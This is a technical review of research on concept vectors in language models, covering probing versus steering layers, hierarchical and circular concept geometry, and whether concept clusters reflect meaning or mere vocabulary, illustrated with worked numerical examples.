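In *Read-Best Is Not Steer-Best*, Wang, Dang and colleagues (2026) compared probing and steering in three models that accept text, sound and images. The best layer for steering emotions was between 48 and 74% of the depth in every model, while the best layer for probing ranged from 29 to 100%. In Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, probing worked best at the last layer, but adding a joy vector there raised the measured probability of joy in the text by 0.02, the same as adding a random vector. Adding joy vectors at four earlier layers raised it by 0.55. Wang and colleagues describe this as a 26-fold gap, though it compares four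 layers with one. Adding a joy vector at layer 18 alone raised the probability by 0.15, about seven times the effect at the last layer, but with only 30 prompts, the confidence interval for that increase just includes zero.

The gap between reading and steering also varies between models. *Steering Without Breaking* (2026) examines diffusion language models, which refine many tokens at once instead of writing from left to right. In one model, probing was most accurate at layer 8, but steering worked best at layers 5 to 7. In another with the same architecture but a different training objective, steering was far stronger at layers 8 to 10. How a model was trained can therefore affect where steering works.

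### Choosing the layer after seeing the results

Many studies compute a score at every layer and report the highest, which makes the result look better than it is. Suppose all 36 layers of a model have a true AUROC of 0.90, and each measurement has an independent random error with a standard deviation of 0.02. The highest of the 36 scores will then be about 0.94 on average, and the layer that produced it will be no better than the rest. Real errors tend to be similar in neighbouring layers, because researchers test every layer on the same texts, so the inflation is usually smaller.

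The location of the best layer can also depend on chance. Gangloff repeated his measurements on 30 random halves of the texts. In a model with 64 layers, the best layer was layer 24 for 10 of the halves and layer 60 for the other 20. A researcher who tested only one of these halves could have confidently concluded that the model represents mathematics at whichever layer came out best.

A researcher can avoid this by fixing the layer in advance, or by choosing it on one set of texts and reporting the score on another. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, fixed the layer at about 44% of the depth in three models. When they later tried ten depths, the fixed layer's AUROC, averaged over three concepts, was within 0.004 of the best layer's in every model. They also looked for a direction that would steer better than the difference in means, choosing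 it on one set of texts and measuring the gain on a second set.

The danger of choosing a layer by its score is greatest in small studies. Scherbakov and colleagues chose their reading layer this way, but their score was a median over 1,036 pairs of concepts, so it had little random error. A study of one concept with 50 test texts could gain several points by chance. Chance can also mislead a researcher who draws a cluster map for every layer and publishes the tidiest. The relations between concepts change so little over the plateau that a cluster found at one layer but not at the layers on either side is probably noise.

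## What shapes other than clusters do related concepts form?

A cluster shows only that some concepts are close together, not that every dog is a mammal, that Monday follows Sunday, or that 1950 falls between 1900 and 2000. Relations like these can arrange concept vectors in other shapes, and researchers have looked for hierarchies, cycles, and curved surfaces or regions. A contrastive pair can detect only part of each shape.

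### Three small examples

Suppose animal is the vector (2, 0, 0), mammal is (2, 1, 0), bird is (2, −1, 0) and dog is (2, 1, 1). Each narrower concept's vector is the broader concept's vector plus a component at a right angle to it. Mammal and bird have a cosine of 0.6 because they share the animal part. Contrasting mammals with birds cancels that part and leaves (0, 2, 0), the difference between the two kinds of animal. To recover the animal part, a researcher would need a different contrast, such as mammals against neutral text.

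If the seven days of the week form a cycle, evenly spaced around a circle, neighbouring days have a cosine of 0.62 and days three apart have a cosine of −0.90. The step from Monday to Tuesday points almost the opposite way to the step from Thursday to Friday, and all seven steps from one day to the next add up to zero. Averaging the differences between "next day" and "this day" over the whole week would therefore give no direction, even though the days are evenly spaced. A contrast between Monday and Thursday gives a direction, but it ranks the days Monday, Sunday, Tuesday, Saturday, Wednesday, Friday, Thursday, because it flattens the two sides of the circle onto one line. A second contrast in another direction is enough to recover the circle's plane.

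When concepts lie on a curve, a contrast between two of them can put them all in the right order, but moving along that contrast can lead off the curve. Suppose 1900 is at (−1, 0), 1950 at (0, 1) and 2000 at (1, 0). The contrast between 2000 and 1900 is (2, 0), which ranks the three years correctly. But adding half of it to 1900 gives (0, 0), where there is no year, instead of 1950.

Taking the difference in means can fail completely when a concept's region is surrounded by its contrasts. If lukewarm is at (0, 0) and the contrast texts are half hot, at (1, 0), and half cold, at (−1, 0), both averages are (0, 0) and the difference is zero.

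### From paired words to simplices

*The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and colleagues, 2024) gives the most detailed theory of hierarchies. It concerns the model's last step, which scores each token in the vocabulary by multiplying the final activation with an output vector for that token. Pairs of words that differ in one respect, such as "man" and "woman" or "king" and "queen", give a direction for that difference. In *The Geometry of Concepts*, Li, Michaud and colleagues looked for the parallelograms that such pairs form, this time among features from sparse autoencoders, which are networks that split activations into many simpler parts. The parallelograms became much cleaner when they removed irrelevant differences such as word length.

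Two independent concepts can still have similar directions because of how the model happens to lay out its vocabulary. Suppose the output vectors are

- man (−2, −1) and woman (0, −1)
- homme (0, 1) and femme (2, 1)

The step from "man" to "woman" is (2, 0) and the step from "man" to "homme" is (2, 2). Their cosine is 0.71, although a word's gender and its language vary independently here. Park and colleagues correct for this with a transformation called whitening:

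g = Cov(γ)^(−1/2) (γ − mean(γ))

Here γ is a token's output vector, and Cov(γ) is a table of how the numbers in these vectors vary together across the vocabulary. Whitening subtracts the average vector and rescales the result so that the vectors vary equally in every direction. In the example, it moves the four words to the corners of a square, and the cosine between the two steps falls to 0. In the theory, the causal inner product is the dot product between vectors in this adjusted space. A matching change to the activations keeps the model's predictions the same.

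Many concepts, such as animal, have no natural opposite. For these, Park and colleagues took a list of words and looked for a vector on which the listed words all score about the same and other words score about zero. A set of categories then forms a shape called a simplex, with one such vector at each corner. Mammal, bird and fish form a triangle, and four categories form a tetrahedron. A poster by the same team, *Geometry of Categorical & Hierarchical Concepts in LLMs*, states that the corners must form a simplex if, for any set of probabilities over the categories, some context leads the model to assign those probabilities.

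### The condition for a hierarchy

The main condition is

ℓ_w · (ℓ_z − ℓ_w) = 0 whenever z is a kind of w

where ℓ_w is the vector for the broader concept and ℓ_z the vector for the narrower one. In words, whatever distinguishes mammals from animals in general lies at a right angle to animal itself. The vectors in the first example satisfy this, since (2, 0, 0) · (0, 1, 0) = 0. A related condition puts the difference between two kinds, such as bird minus mammal, at a right angle to animal. The reasoning is that a push towards animals should raise the probability of all animal words without changing the odds between mammals and birds.

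Park and colleagues tested this on WordNet, a database that sorts English words into a hierarchy. They used 593 groups of nouns and 364 groups of verbs, each with at least 50 words in Gemma-2B's vocabulary, and repeated the work on LLaMA-3-8B. They computed each group's vector from 70% of its words and held out the rest. On a scale where 1 means membership, the held-out words scored close to 1 and random words close to 0. When they shuffled the output vectors among the words, the held-out words also scored close to 0.

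Moving the final activation along the direction from plant to animal raised the log-odds of animal words over plant words by 5.13 on average, but changed those of reptile words over mammal words by an average of only −0.06. Some reptile–mammal word pairs changed more than this, as the standard deviation across pairs was 1.22.

The theory covers only the last layer because whitening requires a fixed set of vectors for the whole vocabulary, which the middle layers don't have. Park and colleagues leave the geometry of those layers as an open question.

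### Would random words do the same?

*Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, a December 2024 post on the forum LessWrong, argues that these patterns appear almost everywhere. It repeats the analysis with emotions, nonsense categories and output vectors from an untrained model. One nonsense category, listed in an earlier version called *The Geometry of Feelings and Nonsense in Large Language Models*, includes toaster, penguin, jelly, cactus and submarine. The plots for nonsense looked much like those for animals. Nonsense categories also formed simplices, which is unsurprising because any three points that aren't on one line form a triangle, which is a simplex.

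The post illustrates the argument with a vocabulary of six letters, whose vectors are at right angles to one another after whitening. If a, b and c are called "bleggs", a alone is called a "lant", and each concept's vector is the average of its letters' vectors, then blegg is (1/3, 1/3, 1/3, 0, 0, 0) and lant is (1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0). The dot product of blegg with lant minus blegg is 0, so this meaningless hierarchy meets the condition. The post adds the letters' vectors instead of averaging them, which gives −2, but averaging fixes the argument. Gemma-2B has about 256,000 tokens and only 2,048 numbers per vector, so its token vectors can't all be at right angles, though random vectors with that many dimensions come close.

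The condition is that the difference between mammal and animal is at a right angle to animal. Mammal itself doesn't have to be, and one reader of the post correctly noted that it isn't in the original plot.

The post also objects that joy words score about zero on the sadness vector, when opposites should score below zero. Under Park and colleagues' definition, zero means only "not sad", which is true of joy words. A contrast between joy and sadness would still give them opposite scores. If joy is (1, 0) and sadness is (0, 1), the contrast is joy minus sadness, or (1, −1), and the two score 1 and −1. Joy and toasters could also get opposite scores this way, so opposite scores on a contrastive pair don't show that the model treats two concepts as opposites.

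Park and colleagues had anticipated part of the objection. When they replaced each concept's parent with a random concept, the cosine moved far from zero, so high dimensions alone do not produce the result. But the condition still held with shuffled output vectors because, as in the six-letter example, the words for mammal are a subset of the words for animal.

They therefore drew a separate random 70% of the words for each concept, so that the mammal sample was no longer a subset of the animal sample. The cosine stayed near 0 for the real vectors but moved to about −0.2 for the shuffled ones. If all word vectors are at right angles to each other and a parent concept has 2.5 times as many words as its child, a rough calculation gives an expected cosine of −0.3/√(2.5 − 0.4), or −0.21. The real vectors don't shift this way because animal words left out of a sample resemble those in it. This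 test is the best evidence that the hierarchy reflects something the model learned, but the post's experiments repeat only the plots and simplices.

What the model learned may be quite simple. Nava and Wyart (2026), in *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, found that words close together in WordNet's hierarchy tend to appear near each other in text. In their example, a taxonomy of organisms, the strength of this tendency falls with the number of steps, d, between two words:

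f(d) = 1.967 × exp(−1.235d)

In vectors built from this formula alone, the cosine is 0.29 between bird and animal (one step apart), 0.08 between bird and fish (two steps) and 0.007 between bird and tree (four steps). Nava and Wyart proved that the principal components of such vectors separate broad branches first, such as plants from animals, and then finer ones, such as birds from fish. They found the same order in simple word vectors and in Gemma-2B's output vectors, using thousands of 15-word trees sampled from WordNet.

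They also repeated Park and colleagues' test on the vectors from the formula. The difference between each child's vector and its parent's was nearly, but not exactly, perpendicular to the parent's vector. The hierarchy is therefore real, but a model could learn it from word statistics without any mechanism specific to hierarchies.

### Lines, planes and curves

For a concept with many members, such as countries, the vectors might lie on a line, a flat surface or a curve. *MAXBENCH* (Appapogu, Behrens and colleagues, September 2026) compared these possibilities using ten methods, four models and six concepts: animals, countries, vehicles, plants, days and years. GPT-5 wrote 100 sentences for each member, such as one about the Great Pyramid ending in "Egypt". The researchers recorded the activation just before the last word, and each method turned these activations into a shape.

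They then picked random points from the shape and blended each one into the model's activation while it answered an unrelated request:

h′ = (1 − α)h + αs

Here h is the activation, s is the sampled point and α sets the strength. If the shape captures animals, the answers should mention a wide range of animals. A judge model scored the answers from 0 to 2 on each of three criteria: expressing the concept, fluency and following the request. A diversity score, also from 0 to 2, measured how evenly the answers covered the concept's members and categories. The final score is the harmonic mean of all four, so a single low score reduces it sharply.

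| Method | All concepts, Gemma-3-1B | Days, Gemma-3-27B | Days, Llama-3.1-8B | Days, Qwen-3.5-4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One direction (difference in means) | 1.04 | 1.33 | 1.39 | 0.55 |
| Flat subspace around the concept's average (five methods) | 1.54–1.59 | 1.76–1.84 | 1.75–1.81 | 1.70–1.72 |
| Closed curve through the seven days | not applicable | 1.93 | 1.71 | 1.73 |
| Asking for the concept in the prompt | 0.98 | 1.87 | 1.86 | 1.80 |

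Appapogu and colleagues conclude that a single direction does not capture such concepts well. Their results suggest that a subspace's location matters more than its number of dimensions. The score of a flat subspace changed little between 1 and 16 dimensions, but it dropped when the researchers moved the subspace from the concept's average to the origin. The single directions in the table also passed through the origin, which may be the main reason they scored badly. In Gemma-3-1B, even random points scattered in every direction around the average scored 1.39, though such points did much worse in the other models.

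A contrastive pair discards exactly this information, because subtracting reptiles from mammals removes where animals are.

The flat subspaces also generalized to animals outside the data. The researchers withheld some animals, or a whole category of them, before fitting each shape. With the best-performing kind of subspace, Gemma-3-1B's answers contained about 72 animals not in the data, compared with 41 for the single direction.

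The curve clearly led only in Gemma-3-27B, and it did worse than the flat subspaces in Llama. It can only be fitted to members with a natural order, so the researchers did not try it on animals or countries, and they reported its results only for days. A flat subspace may do well on days because a circle lies in a plane, and a point inside the circle can still lead the model to name a nearby day. The benchmark therefore measures how useful each shape is for steering, which is weaker evidence about the shape the days form.

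### Concepts as dense regions

In *Beyond Linear Concepts* (October 2026), Specht, Krey and colleagues treat a concept as any region where activations are dense, whatever its shape, rather than as a direction. They reported results for nine models and training stages, from GPT-2 to Qwen3-32B. At each layer, they compressed the activations of 100,000 tokens to 50 dimensions with UMAP, then ran a clustering algorithm that leaves isolated points unassigned. A token can belong partly to several regions.

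The regions covered a median of 45% of tokens, falling from about 65% in early layers to about 40% in late ones, so typically more than half of tokens belonged to no region. The median score for how well dense regions were separated was 0.27, on a scale from −1 to 1. Many of the regions were not about meaning. A model that labelled them classed 53% of those in Qwen3-8B as syntactic and 40% as semantic, while in Llama-3.1-8B the two kinds were about equally common.

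Specht and colleagues used the regions mainly to compare layers. As expected, almost every layer was most similar to one next to it, but standard linear measures showed this nearly as well. The regions distinguished neighbouring layers from the rest more clearly. The best neighbour's similarity was 2.5 standard deviations above the average layer's, compared with 1.3 to 1.9 for the other measures.

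These comparisons don't establish that the regions are curved. The clustering algorithm would also find a flat, round cloud, and some of the gaps may come from UMAP. Still, the method could find a concept like lukewarm in the earlier example, for which the difference in means is zero. But the researcher can't choose the concept in advance and must work out afterwards what each region represents.

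### Can a sentence rearrange the week?

Clear rings seem to be rare. In the discussion of *SAE feature geometry is outside the superposition hypothesis*, a researcher who had searched about 2,000 clusters of features in Mistral-7B reported that only those for the days and the months looked clearly interesting. The researcher added that the search method might have missed others.

Even the ring of days depends on the prompt. In July 2026, David and Fomin (2026), in *Context Is King*, told eight models that the normal calendar no longer applied and gave them a new order, such as one beginning with Wednesday and Monday. They recorded the activation at the last token of many prompts about each day, three-quarters of the way through the model and so later than the middle layers. They averaged the activations for each day, centred the averages, and compared the distances between them with the number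 of steps around the new ring:

steps(i, j) = min(|i − j|, 7 − |i − j|)

In Gemma-31B, the rank correlation averaged over ten random orders was 0.87 with the new order and −0.03 with the ordinary week. Months and clock hours gave similar results. The new order appeared even when the prompt only mentioned a day or asked for a short story, so it did not depend on questions about the order.

A rule could also change the type of shape. When David and Fomin declared some days the parents of others, the ring disappeared and the distances correlated with each day's depth in the family tree (0.67 in Gemma-31B and 0.68 in Qwen-27B). The two models also built trees from unrelated nouns such as apple, river and chair, for which they had no earlier hierarchy to recall.

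Even with the rule, the activations at the token for the day itself still followed the usual order of the week, and the new order appeared only towards the end of the sentence. A concept vector averaged over a whole text could mix the two orders. The rule had less effect on smaller models. Qwen-9B kept the ordinary ring, and Llama-8B formed no clear new one. An earlier experiment by another team taught a new arrangement through examples instead of a rule, and the ordinary ring still dominated.

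To test whether the model uses the new order, David and Fomin replaced the activation for one day with the activation for another. When the question was what follows Monday and they inserted Friday's activation, Gemma-31B named the day after Friday in the new order. It did so for all 42 ordered pairs of days in both orders they tested. Under the normal calendar, the same replacement produced Saturday. Inserting a random vector of the same length produced the matching answer 14% of the time, the rate expected by chance.

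The model therefore combines the day's identity with the stated rule, but this doesn't show that it finds the answer by moving around the ring. Gemma-31B was right only 57% of the time when it had to jump one to six steps without writing out its reasoning, but it was always right when it worked one step at a time.

### "Antonym" is stable, "next" is not

A relation between words can also have a vector, and how stable that vector is across prompt formats depends on the relation. Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2025), in *Analogical Reasoning Inside Large Language Models*, gave two Llama-3.1 models a few example pairs, such as "big" followed by "small", and then a new word to pair in the same way. They presented antonyms and word-category pairs, such as "table" and "furniture", in English, in another language and as multiple-choice questions. A good vector for "antonym" should be the same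 in all three formats.

They looked for such vectors in the attention heads, the separate units of each layer's attention. They summed the outputs of the three heads, all in the early to middle layers, that best grouped prompts by verbal concept. For prompts about the same concept, the resulting vectors had an average similarity of 0.8 across languages and 0.7 between open and multiple-choice questions. The vector could represent the right concept even when the model's answer was wrong.

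When the vectors came from heads chosen for their effect on the answer, however, all the multiple-choice prompts clustered together, whether they were about antonyms or categories. A researcher who collected only multiple-choice prompts could therefore mistake a shared format for a shared concept.

Opiełka and colleagues found no stable vector for "previous" or "next". They tested both concepts on familiar lists, such as weekdays, months, letters and numbers, and on puzzles in which the answer was the letter or word just before or after a marker in a row. The vectors grouped the prompts by whether they used a familiar list and whether they used letters or words, rather than by whether they asked for the previous or next item. The researchers had selected attention heads that grouped the verbal concepts, so the comparison somewhat favours those concepts.

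When weekdays lie on a ring, moving to the next day is a rotation, so no single vector added to every day could produce the following one. This can't explain the whole result, because a row of letters doesn't form a ring and the study compared the outputs of attention heads, not the steps between items. But it does mean that a contrast between "next" and "previous" made from weekdays may not carry over to words in a row, no matter how many weekday pairs are averaged.

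## Do the clusters reflect meaning or wording?

Stories about honesty share a lot of vocabulary with stories about candour. In both, people admit things, apologise and explain what happened, so a program that only counted words would also group the two concepts together. Suppose a typical story about honesty contains "admit" three times and "sorry" twice, one about candour contains "admit" three times and "sorry" once, and one about punctuality contains "sorry" once and "late" four times. The word counts for honesty and candour have a cosine similarity of 0.96, compared with 0.13 for honesty and punctuality.

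Subtracting a contrast removes the setting but not the difference in vocabulary, because "sorry" is common in the honest stories and rare in the dishonest ones. Concept vectors could therefore cluster because of the words in the texts, even if the model represented nothing more. The tests so far suggest that the vectors depend on more than a few telltale words. However, the vectors mostly track what a text is about, which is only part of what it means.

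### Mathematics as a test case

Gangloff chose mathematics because its definitions specify exactly how concepts are related. He used 201 concepts, including 101 structures such as groups, rings and rectangles. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct wrote up to 90 short texts about each one. Gangloff instructed it not to name the concept, but 38% of the texts still named it. He made one set of concept vectors from the activations of four models and a second set from word statistics alone.

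For the second set, he gave every word, and every pair of neighbouring words, a weight in each text:

weight = (1 + log n) × (1 + log((1 + N) / (1 + d)))

Here n is the number of times the term occurs in the text, N is the number of texts, and d is the number of texts that contain the term. In a collection of 9,999 texts, a term that occurs three times in one text has a weight of 11.8 there if only 99 texts contain it, and 2.1 if all 9,999 do. These weights, known as TF-IDF, are standard in search engines. Gangloff then compressed each text's weights to 512 numbers with a method that places terms close together if they tend to occur in the same texts. He averaged these numbers for each concept and centred the results, just as he did with the activations.

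The word statistics identified texts about a concept with an AUROC of 0.98, compared with 0.72 to 0.79 for activations at the last token. Averaging activations over all the tokens raised their AUROC to between 0.95 and 0.97. The comparison somewhat favours the word statistics, because Gangloff calculated the weights from the same texts he was sorting. Even so, it shows that a high AUROC is not evidence that a concept vector reflects more than vocabulary.

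He also tested whether the activations contain information that the words don't. He sorted the texts into 20 bins by their word score for a concept, then measured how well the concept vector separated texts within each bin. The AUROC was 0.59 to 0.64 at the last token and 0.76 to 0.80 with averaging. But the word scores still reached 0.86 within the bins, so the bins were too wide to remove the effect of vocabulary, and the test was inconclusive.

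Word statistics did as well as concept vectors on the models' own reasoning. Gangloff recorded 360 chains of thought from two of the models as they worked through mathematics problems, and used concept vectors to detect techniques such as proof by induction. The vectors detected them with an AUROC of 0.74 to 0.80, and word statistics with 0.78 to 0.80. Even when a model never wrote "induction", it tended to write phrases like "base case". After he removed what the words could predict, the vectors detected techniques no better than chance among problems from the same field.

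### Closeness without inclusion

The more demanding test concerned relations between concepts. Gangloff drew a graph of definitions in which links lead from each structure to more general ones, such as from square to rectangle and from rectangle to parallelogram. Every square is a rectangle, so texts about squares should score highly on the rectangle vector. Most rectangles aren't squares, so texts about rectangles should score lower on the square vector. He measured this with a ratio, which, leaving out a correction for noise, is

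r(a → b) = (v_a · v_b) / (v_b · v_b)

The ratio from a to b is 1 if texts about a score as high on b as texts about b do. Suppose animal is the vector (2, 0, 0) and mammal is (2, 1, 0), as in the ideal hierarchy of Park and colleagues. The ratio from mammal to animal is 4/4, or 1, and the ratio from animal to mammal is 4/5, or 0.8.

The numerator is the same in both directions, so the ratios differ only because the mammal vector is longer. Cosine similarity ignores length, so a cluster map based on cosines can't show which of two concepts includes the other, even if the model represents that relationship.

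Gangloff calculated the ratio for 520 pairs in which one structure includes the other, and compared them with unrelated pairs the same number of steps apart. These are the averages for one 7-billion-parameter model at layer 16 of 28:

| Steps apart in the graph | One includes the other | Unrelated |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.42 | 0.37 |
| 4 | 0.34 | 0.22 |
| 5 | 0.26 | 0.18 |

The ratio falls steadily with distance, so the vectors reflect how close two structures are. The averages are also somewhat higher where one structure includes the other, but this difference is not reliable. When single pairs at the same distance were compared, the pair with inclusion had the higher ratio only 55% of the time (confidence interval 43 to 66%), and 50 to 52% of the time in the other three models. The ratio was higher in the expected direction, from the narrower structure to the broader one, for 54 to 59% of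 pairs, which is also compatible with chance. These results are consistent with a modest effect, but not with anything like the ideal hierarchy, in which every such ratio would be 1. Even between a structure and its immediate parent, the average was 0.72 to 0.85.

Word statistics gave the same pattern, with ratios that fell with distance and no sign of inclusion. Gangloff then used the word ratios to predict the model's ratios and examined the errors. These no longer fell with distance, so the word ratios accounted for the one relation that the vectors had reflected. The result was similar when he used Wikipedia articles instead of generated texts.

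In one test, word statistics reflected the definitions better than the activations did. Gangloff took 21 pairs of structures whose definitions differ by one requirement. For example, a group is a monoid in which every element has an inverse. If a requirement had its own direction, adding it to different structures would shift their vectors the same way. The average cosine between such shifts was 0.03 to 0.06 in the activations and 0.17 in the word statistics.

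These results show that the arrangement of these concept vectors isn't evidence of anything beyond the words in the texts. They don't show that the model represents only vocabulary, because removing everything that words can predict also removes the part of the meaning that the words carry. For example, texts about rings use the words of group theory because every ring is also a group under addition.

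### What the vectors miss and the model represents

To find out whether the model itself lacks information about inclusion, Gangloff tested it on individual objects. The integers under addition form an abelian group, meaning that combining two elements in either order gives the same result. S₃, the group of all ways to rearrange three items, is not abelian. A model that represented only topics would have trouble recognizing that "S₃ is an abelian group" is false, since S₃ and abelian groups belong to the same subject.

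He wrote 2,604 statements of this kind, some with "is" and some with "is not", and trained a probe on the activation at the last token to tell true statements from false ones. To test it on one structure, he trained it only on statements about the others, so it couldn't memorise which objects belonged to the tested structure. It separated true statements from near misses like the one about S₃ with an AUROC of about 0.85 in the 7-billion-parameter model and 0.98 in a 32-billion-parameter model. The same probe trained on word counts reached 0.58 at best. The models therefore represent membership in a way that vocabulary doesn't explain.

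The concept vectors failed this test. Texts about S₃ scored higher on the abelian group vector than texts about the integers. In the smaller model, "the integers are not a field" scored about the same as "the integers are a field". According to Gangloff, this is because concept vectors measure what a text is about. S₃ is the standard first example of a non-abelian group, so texts about it tend to discuss whether the order of multiplication matters, which gives them a high score on the abelian group vector.

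Other texts gave better vectors. Gangloff used questions such as "Is S₃ an abelian group?" and recorded the activation at the token that completes the object's name. The model hasn't yet reached the name of the structure at that point, so the activation reflects only what the model has computed about the object. He averaged these activations for objects that belong to a structure and subtracted the average for objects that don't. On questions about objects he had left out, these vectors identified members with an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.89, while the ordinary concept vectors scored 0.44 to 0.52.

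Both kinds of vector are differences in means, so the choice of texts, token or contrast must be what hides membership, not averaging. Gangloff changed all three at once and can't say which mattered most. But even the new vectors gave a reliably correct answer in at most two of six direct comparisons, such as the integers against S₃, using ordinary texts about the objects.

This failure is easy to see in mathematics because a mathematical text can be about a property that its subject lacks. As Gangloff notes, a text about anger is usually also an angry text, so a study of emotions can't easily separate the two. Honesty may be an intermediate case. A sermon against lying and a confession of a lie are both about honesty, but only the confession involves someone who has been dishonest.

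### Masking the telltale words

Scherbakov and colleagues found large differences in vocabulary between the two stories in each of their pairs, even though the stories share a setup. "Sorry" appears in 39 of 200 English stories about admitting an error and in none of the 200 about hiding one. To measure how well such words distinguish the two poles, they built a TF-IDF vector for each of the 1,036 pairs and tested it on held-out stories. The median AUROC was 0.986, about the same as for activation vectors built from a similar number of stories. Removing 107 common words such as "the" and "to" hardly changed it (0.984). The AUROC was lower for pairs whose poles use similar vocabulary, such as egoism and altruism (0.719) or truthfulness and lying (0.834).

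They then tested whether the vectors depend on these words. For ten pairs, they took the 30 words most typical of each pole and replaced them throughout both sets of stories with vague nouns such as "thing" or "place". They rebuilt the Qwen3-8B vector from the altered stories and compared it with the original. As a control, they did the same with 60 other words. The table shows five of the ten pairs at layer 21, each named by one pole.

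| Concept | AUROC from words alone | Cosine after masking typical words | Cosine after masking other words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-preservation | 0.62 | 0.96 | 0.99 |
| Trust in government | 0.98 | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| Legalism | 1.00 | 0.94 | 1.00 |
| Universalism | 0.97 | 0.91 | 1.00 |
| Utilitarian push | 0.94 | 0.78 | 1.00 |

Eight of the ten masked vectors had a cosine of 0.94 to 0.98 with the original. Scherbakov and colleagues conclude that, for most of these pairs, the vector captures the concept and not only its characteristic vocabulary. Utilitarian push is the clear exception, with a cosine of 0.78, which means that about 39% of the original vector's squared length lies outside the masked vector's direction.

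The test is good evidence that most of these vectors don't depend on a few keywords, but masking leaves the rest of the vocabulary in place. After masking "sorry" and "admit", a story about owning up may still contain "regret", "fault" and "forgive". Both versions of the vector also come from the same stories, so any other quirk of those stories raises the cosine between the two vectors. The team masked ten pairs one at a time and compared each vector only with its own original, so they did not test whether masking changes which concepts lie close together.

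The masking result doesn't contradict Gangloff's, because he compared concept vectors with the whole vocabulary, including two-word phrases, while Scherbakov and colleagues removed 60 words and left thousands. A vector can persist without its most typical words even if the full vocabulary could predict everything it contains. When both studies average over tokens, they also agree that concept vectors and word statistics sort texts about equally well.

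Evidence from the middle layers is also inconclusive. At layer 10 of Qwen3-8B, the multilayer perceptron shrinks the directions for typical words about twice as strongly as it shrinks concept vectors, so the model seems to weaken individual words relative to concepts. *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that token identity is hardest to read with a linear probe in roughly the middle half of a model. But errors driven by wording are most frequent in the same layers, so words may still influence the model even when a probe can't recover them.

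### Can shared words explain clusters across languages?

Stories in different languages are a stronger control than masking. Word counts from Russian stories give almost no information about Mandarin stories, yet in Scherbakov and colleagues' study, a vector from one language had a median cosine of about 0.95 with the vector from the other four.

This agreement implies that at least the closest groups don't come from shared words. A cosine of 0.95 is an angle of about 18 degrees, and warmth and empathy, with a cosine of 0.943, are about 19 degrees apart. If warmth behaves like the median concept, its vector from a single language is therefore at most about 37 degrees from the empathy vector, a cosine of at least 0.79. The two concepts would then remain close even if their stories shared no words.

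If a cluster persists when the language changes, spelling and particular words can't explain it, but it could still reflect what the texts are about rather than what they assert. Models often represent a word and its translation similarly, so a vector could track the presence of apologies in any language without tracking whether anyone is honest.

### Writers, opposites and a stray banana

The habits of the model that writes the stories can also create false similarities. If it always has guilty characters avoid eye contact, the vectors for deception, shame and hiding errors will all partly represent avoided eye contact, and they will look more alike than the concepts are. The disagreement between Scherbakov and colleagues' two writing models suggests that such habits have a measurable effect. Henry's pairs came from 14 language models, and he reports that leaving out any one of them didn't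 change the results. But all 14 may share habits that human writers don't have. Henry describes a test with pairs written by people but has not yet run it.

His pairs also show how a contrast can go wrong unnoticed. Each pair was meant to contrast a text that expresses a concept with one that doesn't. When 31 people rated a sample of the pairs, 14 of the 17 concepts held up well, but moral valence, causation and deception did not. Many of the contrast texts for these three expressed the opposite of the concept instead. For moral valence, they were morally bad rather than neutral, and none of the ten rated pairs passed. The resulting vector represents the difference between good and bad, not the presence of a moral question. On a cluster map, it would probably lie near other contrasts between good and bad things, while a vector made with neutral texts might not.

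No automatic score would have revealed this, since a classifier can separate good from bad as easily as moral from neutral. Henry also found that about 72% of the pairs for exfiltration (smuggling data out of a system) originally had their labels swapped. If the swapped pairs are otherwise like the rest, the average difference is 0.28 − 0.72 = −0.44 times the true one, so its direction is reversed and the concept would appear among its opposites. He corrected the labels and extracted the concept again.

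A further problem is that methods that don't use labels can sort prompts by an irrelevant word instead of by whether they are true. Laurito, Maiya and colleagues (2024) demonstrated this with film reviews in *Cluster-Norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge*. Each review appeared in two prompts, one stating that its sentiment was positive and the other that it was negative, so one prompt was true and the other false. They added an irrelevant word to the end of the prompts, such as "banana" for half of the reviews and "shed" for the rest. On Mistral-7B, the accuracy of contrast-consistent search fell to 0.53, close to guessing, because it often sorted the prompts by the added word. The accuracy of a related method that uses the first principal component fell to 0.51.

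The added word affects the difference between the two versions of a prompt even though it appears in both. Laurito and colleagues propose that this happens because the model also represents combinations, such as "positive" together with "banana". Suppose the difference consists of two numbers. The first is 1 or −1, depending on which version is true, and the second is 3 for "banana" and −3 for "shed". The average over all reviews is (0, 0), so subtracting it changes nothing, and the second number accounts for most of the variation. Subtracting a separate average for each added word leaves only the first number.

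Their method, cluster normalisation, does this without using information about which words were added. It averages the two activations in each pair, to hide which version is true, and clusters the averages. It then centres and rescales the activations within each cluster. Accuracy rose to 0.77 for contrast-consistent search and 0.81 for the principal component method, compared with 0.94 for a classifier trained with labels. The problem remains open, and *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026) tests newer methods on datasets with distracting features of this kind.

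A difference in means is less vulnerable, because the researcher supplies the labels and "banana" cancels if it is equally common on both sides.

### How to design a fair test

To show that a cluster reflects meaning, a researcher should first measure how well a classifier can do using the words alone. In *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026), a TF-IDF classifier detected toxic text and jailbreaks (prompts meant to get around a model's safety training) with an AUROC of 0.90 to 0.98. It did less well on sentiment, where meaning can depend on how words combine, as in "not bad". A concept vector for toxicity would have to outperform such a classifier before we could learn much about the model from its score. Researchers should also test both on the same texts and train the classifier on separate ones.

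The next step is to match the vocabulary of the two sides. "Priya hid nothing and told her manager everything" and "Priya told her manager nothing and hid everything" contain exactly the same words, so counts of single words can't separate them. Pairs of neighbouring words can still separate them ("hid nothing" versus "hid everything"), which is a reason to include such pairs in the baseline, as Gangloff did.

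Scherbakov and colleagues came close to this design by changing only a number. In one prompt, a user reports taking a dose of the painkiller Tylenol, varied from 1,000 to 9,000 mg, and asks for help getting more. Other prompts mention cough syrup, ibuprofen or, as a control, the number of steps the user has walked. In each of three models, the two vectors they plotted rose with the drug doses and stayed nearly flat for the steps. But they had picked those two from 1,036 vectors for rising most with drugs relative to steps, so the selection partly produced the pattern. Choosing the vector in advance would make the test much stronger.

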